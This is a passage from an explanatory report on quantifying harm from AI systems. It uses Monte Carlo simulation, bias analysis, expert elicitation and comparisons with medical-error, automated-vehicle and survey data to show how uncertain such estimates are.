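Multiplying the four low ends gives 50 injuries, and multiplying the four high ends gives 80,000. This range is far too wide if the factors are independent, because the analysts are unlikely to be badly wrong about all four in the same direction. The chance that all four lie below their ranges is 2.5% to the fourth power, or about one in 2.6 million.

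Monte Carlo simulation, named after the casino, gives a more sensible range:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain factor that matches its range.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible number of injuries.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% range runs from roughly the 250th result to the 9,750th.

Three of the 10,000 draws might look like this:

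| q | e | a | h | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.1% | 17% | 0.6% | 996 |
| 2.4 | 4.2% | 24% | 2.9% | 7,016 |
| 1.9 | 3.7% | 22% | 0.4% | 619 |

There is a shortcut if every factor follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape suits doubts of the "half or double" kind. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent logarithms add too. For a factor whose 95% range is k times either way, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

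σ = ln(k) / 1.96

The variance, σ², is 0.125 for each factor with a range of two either way and 0.674 for h. The total is 1.049, so σ for the product is 1.024. Reversing the formula gives a k of about 7.4, and the 95% range for injuries is about 270 to 14,900.

The largest share of the variance, 64%, comes from h. If the developer measured the error rate perfectly, the range would still be about 300 to 13,200. Knowing h to within a factor of two either way would narrow the range much more, to between 500 and 8,000. Better benchmarks can therefore do little to narrow this estimate until somebody studies what happens to patients.

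The median is still 2,000, but the mean is higher because a few very bad possibilities pull it up:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 2,000 × 1.69, or about 3,400

(The e here is the mathematical constant, not the error rate.) Choosing the median or the mean can reverse a conclusion. Against a baseline of exactly 2,500 injuries, using the median gives 500 injuries prevented by the chatbot, while using the mean gives about 900 extra injuries. An expected number of injuries is a mean, so 3,400 is the figure to use for H.

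Log-normal distributions have no upper limit, so they can produce probabilities above 100%. That hardly ever happens with the chatbot's values, but a factor with a middle value of 60% would need another distribution, such as the beta, which stays between 0% and 100%.

### Draws in the Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the health lost to hundreds of diseases and risks worldwide, uses the same approach on a very large scale. It keeps each uncertain quantity as a set of draws and passes the draws from one step to the next. *Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females and sexual violence* describes how this works in the 2023 edition. The researchers take 1,000 draws of exposure, reduce them to 250, and combine them with 250 draws of the relative risks to get 250 attributable fractions. The final 95% interval runs from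 the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the draws, so it includes uncertainty from every step.

Some calculations in earlier editions used 500 draws. *Burden of Dementia in Europe, 1990–2023* reports that, in simulations, halving the number of draws did not affect the results. Using more draws reduces the random error from sampling but not the uncertainty in the inputs.

*Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, a study of long working hours from a similar project by the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, draws relative risks from log-normal distributions. It lists selection bias and confounding as possible sources of uncertainty alongside statistical error. Drawing values this way does not correct for confounding in the studies behind a relative risk, which would leave the draws centred on the wrong value.

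### Putting a number on bias

Analysts use quantitative bias analysis to try to correct for such problems. They state how large a bias might be, work out what the result would have been without it, and repeat this for a range of plausible values.

Suppose a very large study finds that chatbot users have 1.5 times the risk of some injury, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 1.55. The researchers did not record who was already in poor health, which triples the risk. The distortion from this is

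bias factor = (1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of users and non-users in poor health, and R is the relative risk from poor health, in this case 3. The corrected relative risk is the observed relative risk divided by the bias factor. The table assumes that 20% of non-users are in poor health.

| Users in poor health | Corrected relative risk | Share of users' cases due to the chatbot |
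|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.50 | 33% |
| 30% | 1.31 | 24% |
| 40% | 1.17 | 14% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 5% |

Most of these values lie far outside the study's narrow interval. In a fuller analysis, researchers would draw p₁, p₀ and R at random thousands of times and add sampling error to each result. The resulting range would reflect both sources of uncertainty, but not any bias the researchers had not considered.

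Uncertainty about the model itself is harder to express as a distribution, and the usual remedy is to try several models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, recommends this for AI. It cites weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Weighting models this way requires outcomes to check their predictions against, and there are hardly any for chatbot injuries. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all use the same guess for h.

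### Keeping variation apart from ignorance

An analyst who runs a single simulation can confuse differences between people's risks with uncertainty about their average risk. Suppose 95% of the chatbot's users have a yearly risk of injury between one-tenth and ten times the typical user's. If these risks are log-normal and average 2 in 10,000, the typical user's risk is about 1 in 10,000, and 2.5% of users, or 250,000 people, have a risk above 1 in 1,000.

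But the average is also uncertain. Two-stage simulation accounts for this uncertainty by placing one loop inside another. The outer loop draws values of q, e, a and h, which raise or lower everyone's risk together. For each draw, the inner loop simulates thousands of different users and counts how many have a risk above 1 in 1,000.

The result is a range for the *share* of people at high risk. With the chatbot's values, it runs from about 0.01% of users (1,200 people) to 40% (4 million). Mixing both kinds of spread in one loop would instead put 7% of draws above 1 in 1,000. A reader couldn't tell from that figure whether 7% of users were certainly at high risk or there was a 7% chance that everyone was. A developer would respond very differently to those two situations.

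### When errors arrive together

The range of 270 to 14,900 assumes that the analysts' mistakes about the four factors are unrelated, but they may well be related. If a grader tends to miss wrong answers that look plausible, the measured error rate, e, is too low. The estimate of a is then also too low, because people are more likely to follow the missed errors than the obvious ones.

The median is 2,000 in every row of this table.

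| Correlation between the logarithms | 95% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 to 14,900 | 3,400 |
| 0.5 between e and a | 240 to 16,700 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 between every pair of factors | 100 to 39,000 | 6,300 |
| Perfect correlation between all four | 50 to 80,000 | 11,800 |

One moderate correlation widens the range only slightly, but several together widen it a lot. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives the correct range only in the last row. Correlations can also be negative and narrow the range, for instance if people learn to distrust a chatbot that is often wrong.

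Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption requires a correlation for each pair of factors, which means ten correlations for five factors and 45 for ten. Analysts may end up guessing correlations that they know even less about than the factors. Where data exist, they can estimate the correlations instead, as *Forecasting life expectancy, years of life lost, and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* does by sampling the parameters of each fitted model jointly.

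Independence also matters when adding up groups. *Burden of disease in francophone Africa, 1990–2017* combines ages, sexes and places on the assumption that their uncertainties are independent. If 100 equal groups are each uncertain by 50% either way, this assumption makes the total uncertain by only about 5%. If the uncertainty comes from one mistake shared by all the groups, the total is uncertain by 50%.

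AI failures also cluster because many people use the same model. Ten thousand doctors make mostly separate mistakes, but a faulty update to a chatbot reaches all its users at once. Something like this has happened with less serious failures, such as the jump in hateful content that Williams and colleagues measured between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Suppose the chatbot causes 1,000 injuries in an ordinary year, and each year there is a 5% chance of a bad update that causes 20,000 more. The long-run average is 2,000 injuries a year, but 19 years in 20 have about 1,000 and the other has about 21,000. If injuries were independent, with the same average, nearly every year would have between 1,900 and 2,100. Someone who watched for three years would have an 86% chance of seeing no bad update, and in that case would probably conclude that the chatbot was half as dangerous as it is.

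Safeguards can also fail together. If a second model checks every answer and misses 10% of the wrong ones, a 5% error rate falls to 0.5%. A checker built on the same model might be prone to the same mistakes and miss 60%, which would leave 3%.

### A $10,000 copyright bill

Yu and colleagues use a benchmark result to estimate a financial harm, the amount a platform running GPT-4 Turbo might owe each year for reproducing copyrighted text. They start from jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

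| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with ten queries each |
| Jailbreak attempts | 1% | WildChat |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.6% | HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests |
| Infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright cases divided by takedown notices |
| Cost of each lawsuit | $31,591 | 202 US damages awards, 2011–2020 |

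Multiplying the first three rows gives 219 infringing answers a year. Including the fourth gives 0.44 lawsuits a year, and the product of all the rows is about $13,800. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000. They present this estimate as an illustration of the method, not a forecast, but several of the factors would mislead anyone who copied them.

The number of queries depends on the assumed size of the platform. A thousand daily users is very small by current standards, and with a million the same method gives $10 million. The 1% is the share of all conversations that match known jailbreaks, used because nobody knows how many of those concern copyright. If one in 20 does, the estimate is 20 times too high. On the other hand, the calculation omits requests for paywalled articles that don't use a jailbreak.

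The 0.6% applies to one set of jailbreak templates and one old model. The 0.2% comes from dividing 3,944 federal cases a year by about 2 million takedown notices. A copyright owner has to find an infringement before sending a notice, and may never see text that a chatbot gave to one user in private. Many lawsuits also end without an award. Both problems make the estimate too high. However, a publisher might sue once over thousands of answers, and then it would be wrong to multiply failures by a fixed chance of a lawsuit.

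The cost has a mathematical problem. The formula calls for the expected loss, which is a mean, but $31,591 is the middle of a log-normal distribution. Yu and colleagues put the points two standard deviations below and above it at $345 and $2.9 million, so σ is about 2.26, and

mean = $31,591 × e^(2.26²/2), or about $405,000

This is roughly 13 times the figure they used, and it raises the annual estimate from $10,000 to about $130,000. They say they wanted to represent typical awards and not rare, catastrophic ones, but under their distribution the largest 16% of awards account for about 90% of the expected loss. The log-normal curve may fit those large awards badly, so taking the plain average of the 202 awards would be safer.

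### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When a link has no data at all, analysts can ask experts for estimates, as nuclear regulators do for reactor accidents. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step of a cyberattack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and installs malware. They told cybersecurity experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, then asked how often it would succeed with a model that could solve hacking puzzles up to a given difficulty. The puzzles came from Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took on each.

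The researchers invited 20 experts. After excluding two who misread the question, they had estimates from seven experts for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the rest. The experts worked in two separate groups, with 15 minutes per puzzle to read, estimate, discuss and revise. The table gives their revised estimates.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
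| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A thought that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would transform a group of mediocre criminals. Group B thought that people can learn little from tidy puzzles about real attacks, which involve many messy problems at once. Discussion seems to have made the estimates within each group more alike. One member of group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. The five estimates in the last row may therefore be closer to two independent opinions than to five.

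Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had, which the scenario did not specify. Even so, the disagreement between the groups adds less uncertainty to a product than the chatbot's h does. Group A's average for the hardest puzzle is 1.9 times group B's, while h is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

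Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the idea to whole attacks in December 2025. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate these values without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
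5. Ask experts how each value would change at different benchmark scores.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

To check the third step, the researchers gave one expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so it never combines one expert's low estimate of the number of attackers with another's high estimate of the damage. It does not separate variation from ignorance, or account for the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack that works more often. The researchers also warn that if tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, estimates based on those tests will all be too low.

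A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, which required 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others did not. One expert estimated that a value would be a third as large with AI as without it.

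For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans' probabilities on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. They also gave narrower ranges. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the total risk, partly because replacing a wide, lopsided range with a narrow one lowers the mean. In the chatbot example, narrowing h from a factor of five to a factor of two either way would likewise lower the mean from 3,400 injuries to 2,600, with every middle value unchanged. The lower mean is right if the narrower range reflects new evidence, but not if it reflects overconfidence.

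Simulated experts can also err in the other direction. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared their estimates with those from the Cybench workshop and found that Claude Opus 4.1's were systematically higher, typically differing from group A's by about 13 percentage points.

The companion report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That seems right even for cybersecurity, which is one of the easier subjects. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incidents, while those assessing biological weapons mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Health chatbots fall somewhere in between, because emergency doctors have seen many patients who arrived late, but few would know how often a chatbot's reassurance was the reason.

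### When a wide range is good enough

A range is too wide for a decision if some values in it would justify acting and others would not. Suppose the chatbot's developer could send urgent questions to a nurse, which would prevent half of the injuries. If the service is worth paying for when it prevents at least 100 injuries, it is worth paying for when the chatbot would otherwise cause at least 200. The whole range of 270 to 14,900 is above 200, so the developer can decide now even though the upper end is 55 times the lower.

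If the service has to prevent 1,500 injuries, the chatbot must be causing at least 3,000, and the chance of that is about 35%. The mean is 3,400, so someone who goes by expected numbers would still pay for the nurses. That choice depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which the analysts know least about. If the delay is short, it would be better to study h first. The range is also too wide to show whether the chatbot does more good than harm. Against a known baseline of 2,500 injuries, there is a 41% chance that it does more harm.

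As with the two radiation shields, a comparison can be reliable even when the separate estimates are very uncertain, because shared factors cancel out. Suppose a new version of the chatbot has an error rate of 3% instead of 5%, and testing shows that the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.6 (95% range 0.46 to 0.78). The range for injuries is about 270 to 14,900 with the old version and 160 to 8,900 with the new one. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the new version is very probably safer, because the same q, a and h apply to both.

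Yu and colleagues make such a comparison in a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. They had to assume how often teenagers have such conversations, but they used the same assumption for both models, so it cancels out. Both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, and the difference arises mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding where an improvement would reach the most people, but not for choosing the safer chatbot.

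Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on such rankings may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Two models could give estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold and still rank the same safeguard first. But if the new chatbot's remaining errors are more convincing, the factor *a* no longer cancels out, and a 70% rise in *a* would wipe out the benefit of reducing the error rate from 5% to 3%.

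## How such estimates compare with recorded harm

The best check on an estimate based on error rates is a separate count of the people who were hurt. Few such counts exist for AI, but medicine has a close precedent. For decades, researchers have estimated how many patients die because of medical error, some by multiplying rates and others by examining individual deaths. Their estimates for American hospitals range from about 5,000 to more than 250,000 deaths a year.

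### Two studies behind one range

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical error killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The lower figure comes from a study of Utah and Colorado and the higher one from a study of New York, so the range is not a margin of error. In both studies, doctors read hospital records to find adverse events, which are injuries caused by patients' medical care rather than by their disease. The institute then scaled up the deaths that seemed preventable in each study to the whole country. Adverse events were nearly as common in Utah and Colorado (2.9% of admissions) as in New York (3.7%), but 13.6% of them led to death in New York and only 6.6% in the other two states.

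*How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of this evidence, supports the rates of adverse events but finds the number of preventable deaths much less certain, because nobody had formally assessed how reliable the judgements of preventability were. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, recount that Leape, a chief investigator on the New York study, argued in 1993 that 78% of 180,000 deaths from medical care were preventable, not 51%. That change in judgement alone raises the number of preventable deaths from 91,800 to 140,400.

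### From 35 deaths to 250,000

Makary and Daniel estimated that medical error causes 251,454 deaths a year in the United States, which would make it the country's third most common cause of death. They averaged four estimates of how often a hospital stay ends in a preventable death and multiplied the average by the 35.4 million admissions in 2013.

| Where the data came from | Admissions | Deaths linked to adverse events | Preventable deaths per admission | National total |
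|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades, a ratings company | 37 million | 389,576 | 0.71% | 251,454 |
| Government inspectors, older patients | 838 | 12 | 0.62% | 219,579 |
| Three hospitals | 795 | 9 | 1.13% | 400,201 |
| Ten North Carolina hospitals | 2,341 | 14 | 0.38% | 134,581 |
| **Simple average** | | | **0.71%** | **251,454** |

The multiplication is correct, but one of the inputs looks wrong. HealthGrades' 389,576 deaths are 1.05% of 37 million admissions, not 0.71%, and using 1.05% would raise the final total to about 282,000.

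A simple average also gives a study of 795 admissions the same weight as one of 37 million. The three smaller studies found only 35 deaths in total. The study of 795 admissions found nine, so from sampling error alone, a national estimate based on it could range from about 180,000 to 760,000 deaths.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) argue in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that the result is very likely wrong, mainly because the three small studies set out to count injuries and had no method for deciding why a patient died. They give the example of an intensive-care patient with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic to which the patient is known to be allergic. If the patient dies of organ failure a week later, an error came before the death but probably didn't cause it. The extrapolation is also a problem because the inspectors had looked at patients on Medicare, most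 of whom are over 65, while the most common reason for an American hospital stay is the birth of a baby.

HealthGrades multiplied the number of hospital-acquired conditions, such as bloodstream infections, by the deaths attributed to each. Patients who get these conditions are often sicker to begin with. In one analysis, those who caught the gut infection *C. difficile* already had an 8.0% risk of dying, compared with 1.8% for other patients. The method can also count a patient with two such conditions as two deaths. The Leapfrog group used a similar method without double-counting and estimated 206,021 deaths.

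Shojania and Dixon-Woods seem to mistake the 389,576 deaths for an annual figure when they object that it would be over half of all deaths in American hospitals. But the figure comes from 37 million Medicare admissions, which is more than the total admissions to all American hospitals in 2013, so it must cover all three years from 2000 to 2002. That makes about 130,000 deaths a year, or roughly a sixth of hospital deaths.

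### Starting from the deaths

Other researchers start with patients who died and ask whether better care would have saved them. Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 12,503 deaths, and found that reviewers had judged 3.1% to be preventable (95% interval 2.2% to 4.1%). In the United States, that would be 22,165 deaths a year. Rodwin cautioned that the studies came from Canada and Europe, and that errors may have become rarer since the Institute of Medicine's report, partly because of the alarm it caused (Medical Xpress, 2020).

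Makary and Daniel's total is 11 times as high. The two results would be compatible if better care would have prevented only one in 11 of the deaths that Makary and Daniel attribute to error. This seems quite plausible, because very sick patients receive more treatment, which gives staff more chances to make mistakes, and these patients are also more likely to die whatever the staff do.

### Preventable in whose opinion?

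Whether a death was preventable remains a matter of judgment even when reviewers examine each case. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes a study Hayward and Hofer published that year, in which 14 specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% as "probably or definitely preventable". Applied to about 715,000 hospital deaths a year, these percentages give 162,000 preventable deaths by the looser standard and 43,000 by the stricter one.

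The reviewers also disagreed about which deaths were preventable. If 1% of deaths are preventable, and reviewers recognise all of those but wrongly count 5% of the others as preventable, they will report about 6%. AI graders have the same problem with false alarms, and in both cases there is no answer key to reveal the error.

Hayward and Hofer then asked how long the patients would have lived with optimal care, and their national estimate fell to between 5,000 and 15,000 deaths. Many people who die in hospital are close to death for other reasons, and preventing an error may give them only days or weeks. Rodwin and colleagues found two studies that counted only patients expected to live more than three months, in which 0.5% to 1.0% of deaths were preventable. They used the top of that range to estimate 7,150 such deaths in the US. The bottom would give about 3,600.

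These deaths are still harms, even when a person loses only three weeks with their family. Years of life lost would measure that loss better than a count of deaths, which can only include or exclude each one.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off for calling a death avoidable. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, counted a death in an English hospital as avoidable if reviewers put the chance that it could have been avoided at 50% or more. Suppose that among 100 deaths, four had a 60% chance of being avoidable, 20 had a 10% chance, and the rest had none. This rule gives four avoidable deaths, while adding up the probabilities gives 4.4 (2.4 + 2.0), nearly half of it from deaths the rule excludes.

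APSF (2001), the newsletter of a US foundation for safety in anaesthesia, published a rebuttal of Hayward and Hofer's conclusion, noting that their 6% was close to the 8% in the New York study. It also suggested that by 2001 many doctors resented the Institute of Medicine's figures, and that this could have influenced the reviewers. Estimates also vary widely between hospitals. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, cite earlier studies in which 6% to 27% of deaths were preventable. An analyst who compares an AI estimate with a "direct" count therefore needs to know how the reviewers made their decisions.

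### A harm chain for misdiagnosis

The medical estimate that most resembles the harm chain comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they in effect calculated

serious harms = new cases × share misdiagnosed × share of those seriously harmed

About 952,000 Americans a year have a stroke. Doctors initially miss 17.5% of these strokes, and about 56% of the patients they miss suffer serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability. That is roughly 93,000 people a year. The paper gives 94,000, presumably because it used unrounded rates.

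Adding the other diseases, and less common vascular events, infections and cancers, brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had suggested that these three categories account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to cover all diseases. The result was 795,000 people a year, of whom 371,000 die and 424,000 are left disabled.

Monte Carlo simulation gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Dividing the range for the three categories, 454,000 to 776,000, by 0.758 gives almost exactly the same result, so the simulation seems to have included no uncertainty in the three categories' 75.8% share of the total. If the true share were 65%, the central estimate would be 928,000, and if it were 85%, it would be 709,000.

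The evidence is weakest for the last step, from error to harm, as it is for chatbots. The error rates come from 47 studies of 942,916 patients, but the chance of serious harm after an error comes from five studies with 1,216 errors. The researchers adjusted that chance for each disease using malpractice claims. It also can't safely be applied to other settings. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, five of 52 patients with a diagnostic error (about 10%) suffered major harm. The share is 40% in Newman-Toker and colleagues' three categories, probably because they considered only dangerous diseases.

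Newman-Toker and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the patient was misdiagnosed and then suffered serious harm from the disease. This is closer to gross harm than net harm, because some patients would have died or been disabled even after a correct diagnosis. They cite evidence that a correct initial diagnosis of the most common type of stroke is associated with about a fivefold reduction in death or disability. If that reduction held for all strokes and were entirely due to the diagnosis, about 75,000 of the 94,000 harms would be preventable. They acknowledge that the preventable share is uncertain.

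The study's comparisons with other evidence partly support its estimates. Its method gives about 105,000 deaths from misdiagnosis in hospitals, compared with 82,000 from autopsy studies and 72,000 from studies of adverse events, both with wide ranges. But the full estimate attributes 14.1% of all American deaths to misdiagnosis, above the 95% interval from hospital autopsies (5.2% to 13.1%). A more conservative version, which counts only each patient's main diagnosis, gives 549,000 serious harms and 9.8% of deaths.

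A later review of individual records gave a lower figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *The prevalence of hospital diagnosis errors* reports that physicians examined the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care, and judged that diagnostic errors had contributed to 121 of 1,863 deaths, or 6.5%. The same share of all hospital deaths would be about 46,000 a year. That is too high as a count of preventable deaths, because an error can contribute to the death of a patient who would have died anyway. But reviewers also can't see a missed disease that left no trace in the notes, and few American hospitals now do many of the autopsies that could reveal one.

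The table puts all these figures on one scale.

| Estimate for US hospitals | Deaths a year | Share of 715,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 35% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, misdiagnosis only | 105,000 | 15% |
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000–98,000 | 6–14% |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 3.1% |
| Hayward and Hofer | 5,000–15,000 | 0.7–2.1% |
| Rodwin and colleagues, over three months to live | 7,150 | 1.0% |

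### Automated vehicles

Estimates of harm from AI are easiest to check against recorded harm for automated vehicles. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year.

Even so, comparing the crash rate of automated cars with that of human drivers can mislead, because people don't report every crash. Suppose that automated cars have four crashes per million miles, all of them reported, while human drivers have six but report only three, because nobody calls the police about a scratched bumper. The automated cars would be safer, but their reported crash rate would be higher. Comparing only crashes serious enough for an ambulance would avoid most of this bias, but such crashes are rarer, so the cars would have to drive much further to produce a reliable rate. If human drivers kill one person per 100 million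 miles, the rule of three implies that an automated fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Any such comparison also has to match the roads, the weather and the time of day.

### What incident databases miss

Nobody has to report incidents involving most AI systems, so researchers rely on databases compiled largely from news stories. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much one such database, the AI Incident Database, can show about risk. Like Santoro, they argue that incident counts alone can't measure risk.

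Borrowing from epidemic surveillance, they defined six phases for a type of incident, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare cases under control. They then assigned a phase to each month for automated vehicles, once from the database and once from California's collision records. The two agreed in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.)

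Monthly totals were barely correlated either (0.123), and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

The result is a strong reason not to read trends from news-based counts, but some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. They matched in a third of the remaining 39. The database also included Teslas under human supervision and crashes in other states, neither of which would appear in California's records of automated test vehicles.

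Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than growing danger, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

The researchers believe experts can learn more from the database by reading the reports. From their own reading, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. These are sensible turning points, but the researchers chose them already knowing the industry's history. A fairer test would ask experts to identify such changes as they happen.

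For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), there is no official record to compare estimates with. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of exposure. That may track the supply of tools, but it doesn't measure how many fakes people see. Readers may not notice such limits. Four days after the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian ran a story whose headline attributed its claim to a "study".

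### Five million Britons

Surveys can find harms that newspapers never report. In August 2026, the price-comparison company Uswitch announced that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million people in Britain. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,000 adults by the polling firm Opinium. Of the 837 who had asked AI for advice, 23% said yes when asked whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem".

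The arithmetic is correct. The 23% is about 193 people, or 9.8% of the whole sample, and 9.8% of 55 million adults is 5.4 million. Given sampling error, the total could be roughly 4.7 to 6.1 million.

The word "harmed" is harder to defend. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). A health scare may involve no injury, and the estimate of 1.3 million people who had one is scaled up from about 46 respondents. The question also covered any time in the past, so the total isn't comparable with injuries per year.

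Respondents had to decide whether the chatbot caused the problem. Someone who lost money on an investment may blame the chatbot for a decision they would have made anyway. If 5% of the people without a chatbot problem said yes by mistake, the true share would be 19% and the total 4.4 million. The survey could also undercount harm, because people may never discover that advice was wrong, and those who died because of it can't respond. Uswitch has a commercial interest in publicity, which is a reason to check how it worded the question but not to dismiss the answers.

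An earlier survey for four British regulators gives a lower figure. DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports that among people who had noticed problems with AI tools, 11% said that these had harmed them or someone else. The survey had 4,000 respondents in January 2025, of whom 1,433 answered this question. About 158 people therefore reported harm, which is 4% of the sample and equivalent to some 2.2 million adults. The report also states that 70% of users had noticed no problems, but it has probably swapped the two groups, because 1,433 is 70% of the 2,037 users surveyed. If the statement were correct, the total would be about 0.9 million.

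Some of the harms in the regulators' survey did not come from AI errors, such as being caught using AI for university work where it was forbidden. Growth in AI use between the two surveys could explain part of the difference, as could Uswitch's inclusion of embarrassment.

Both surveys are consistent with a low rate of serious injury. If each of Uswitch's advice-seekers had asked 100 questions, a 0.26% chance of a "real problem" per question would be enough for 23% of them to have had one. In the invented health chatbot example, 5% of answers are wrong and users act on 20% of those, so about a quarter of the wrong answers acted on would have to cause a problem to reach 0.26%. That share is believable for embarrassment and small losses, but far too high for serious injuries.

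### Looking for chatbots in medical records

Medical records could connect chatbot use to a diagnosis. Researchers can search clinical notes for the names of chatbots and have doctors judge whether the patient's use made an illness worse. Suppose a search of 100,000 psychiatric patients' notes finds 300 that mention a chatbot, and doctors judge that 60 of those patients were harmed. The share of patients with *recorded* harm is then 6 in 10,000. This figure can't be used as the risk to chatbot users, because the notes don't record how many other patients used a chatbot without harm, and they leave out people who never sought treatment.

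The true number could be much higher if clinicians rarely ask about chatbots, or lower if some patients' delusions would have grown without a chatbot. A cohort study that recorded chatbot use before anyone fell ill would deal with both problems better than a search of old notes.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases a search has missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. If the lists are independent,

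total cases = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both

If the notes contain 60 cases, a survey of the same patients finds 50, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 300. The two lists together contain only 100 of these. But severe cases are likely to appear on both lists, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose the invented health chatbot is in use and hospitals trace 100 serious injuries a year to it, but the harm chain estimate was 2,000. The simplest explanation is under-reporting. If hospitals identify 5% of cases, the two figures agree exactly. Because the estimate's 95% range is 270 to 14,900 injuries, any detection rate from about 0.7% to 37% would make the recorded count compatible with it. The 100 cases therefore can't refute the estimate until somebody measures how many cases hospitals miss.

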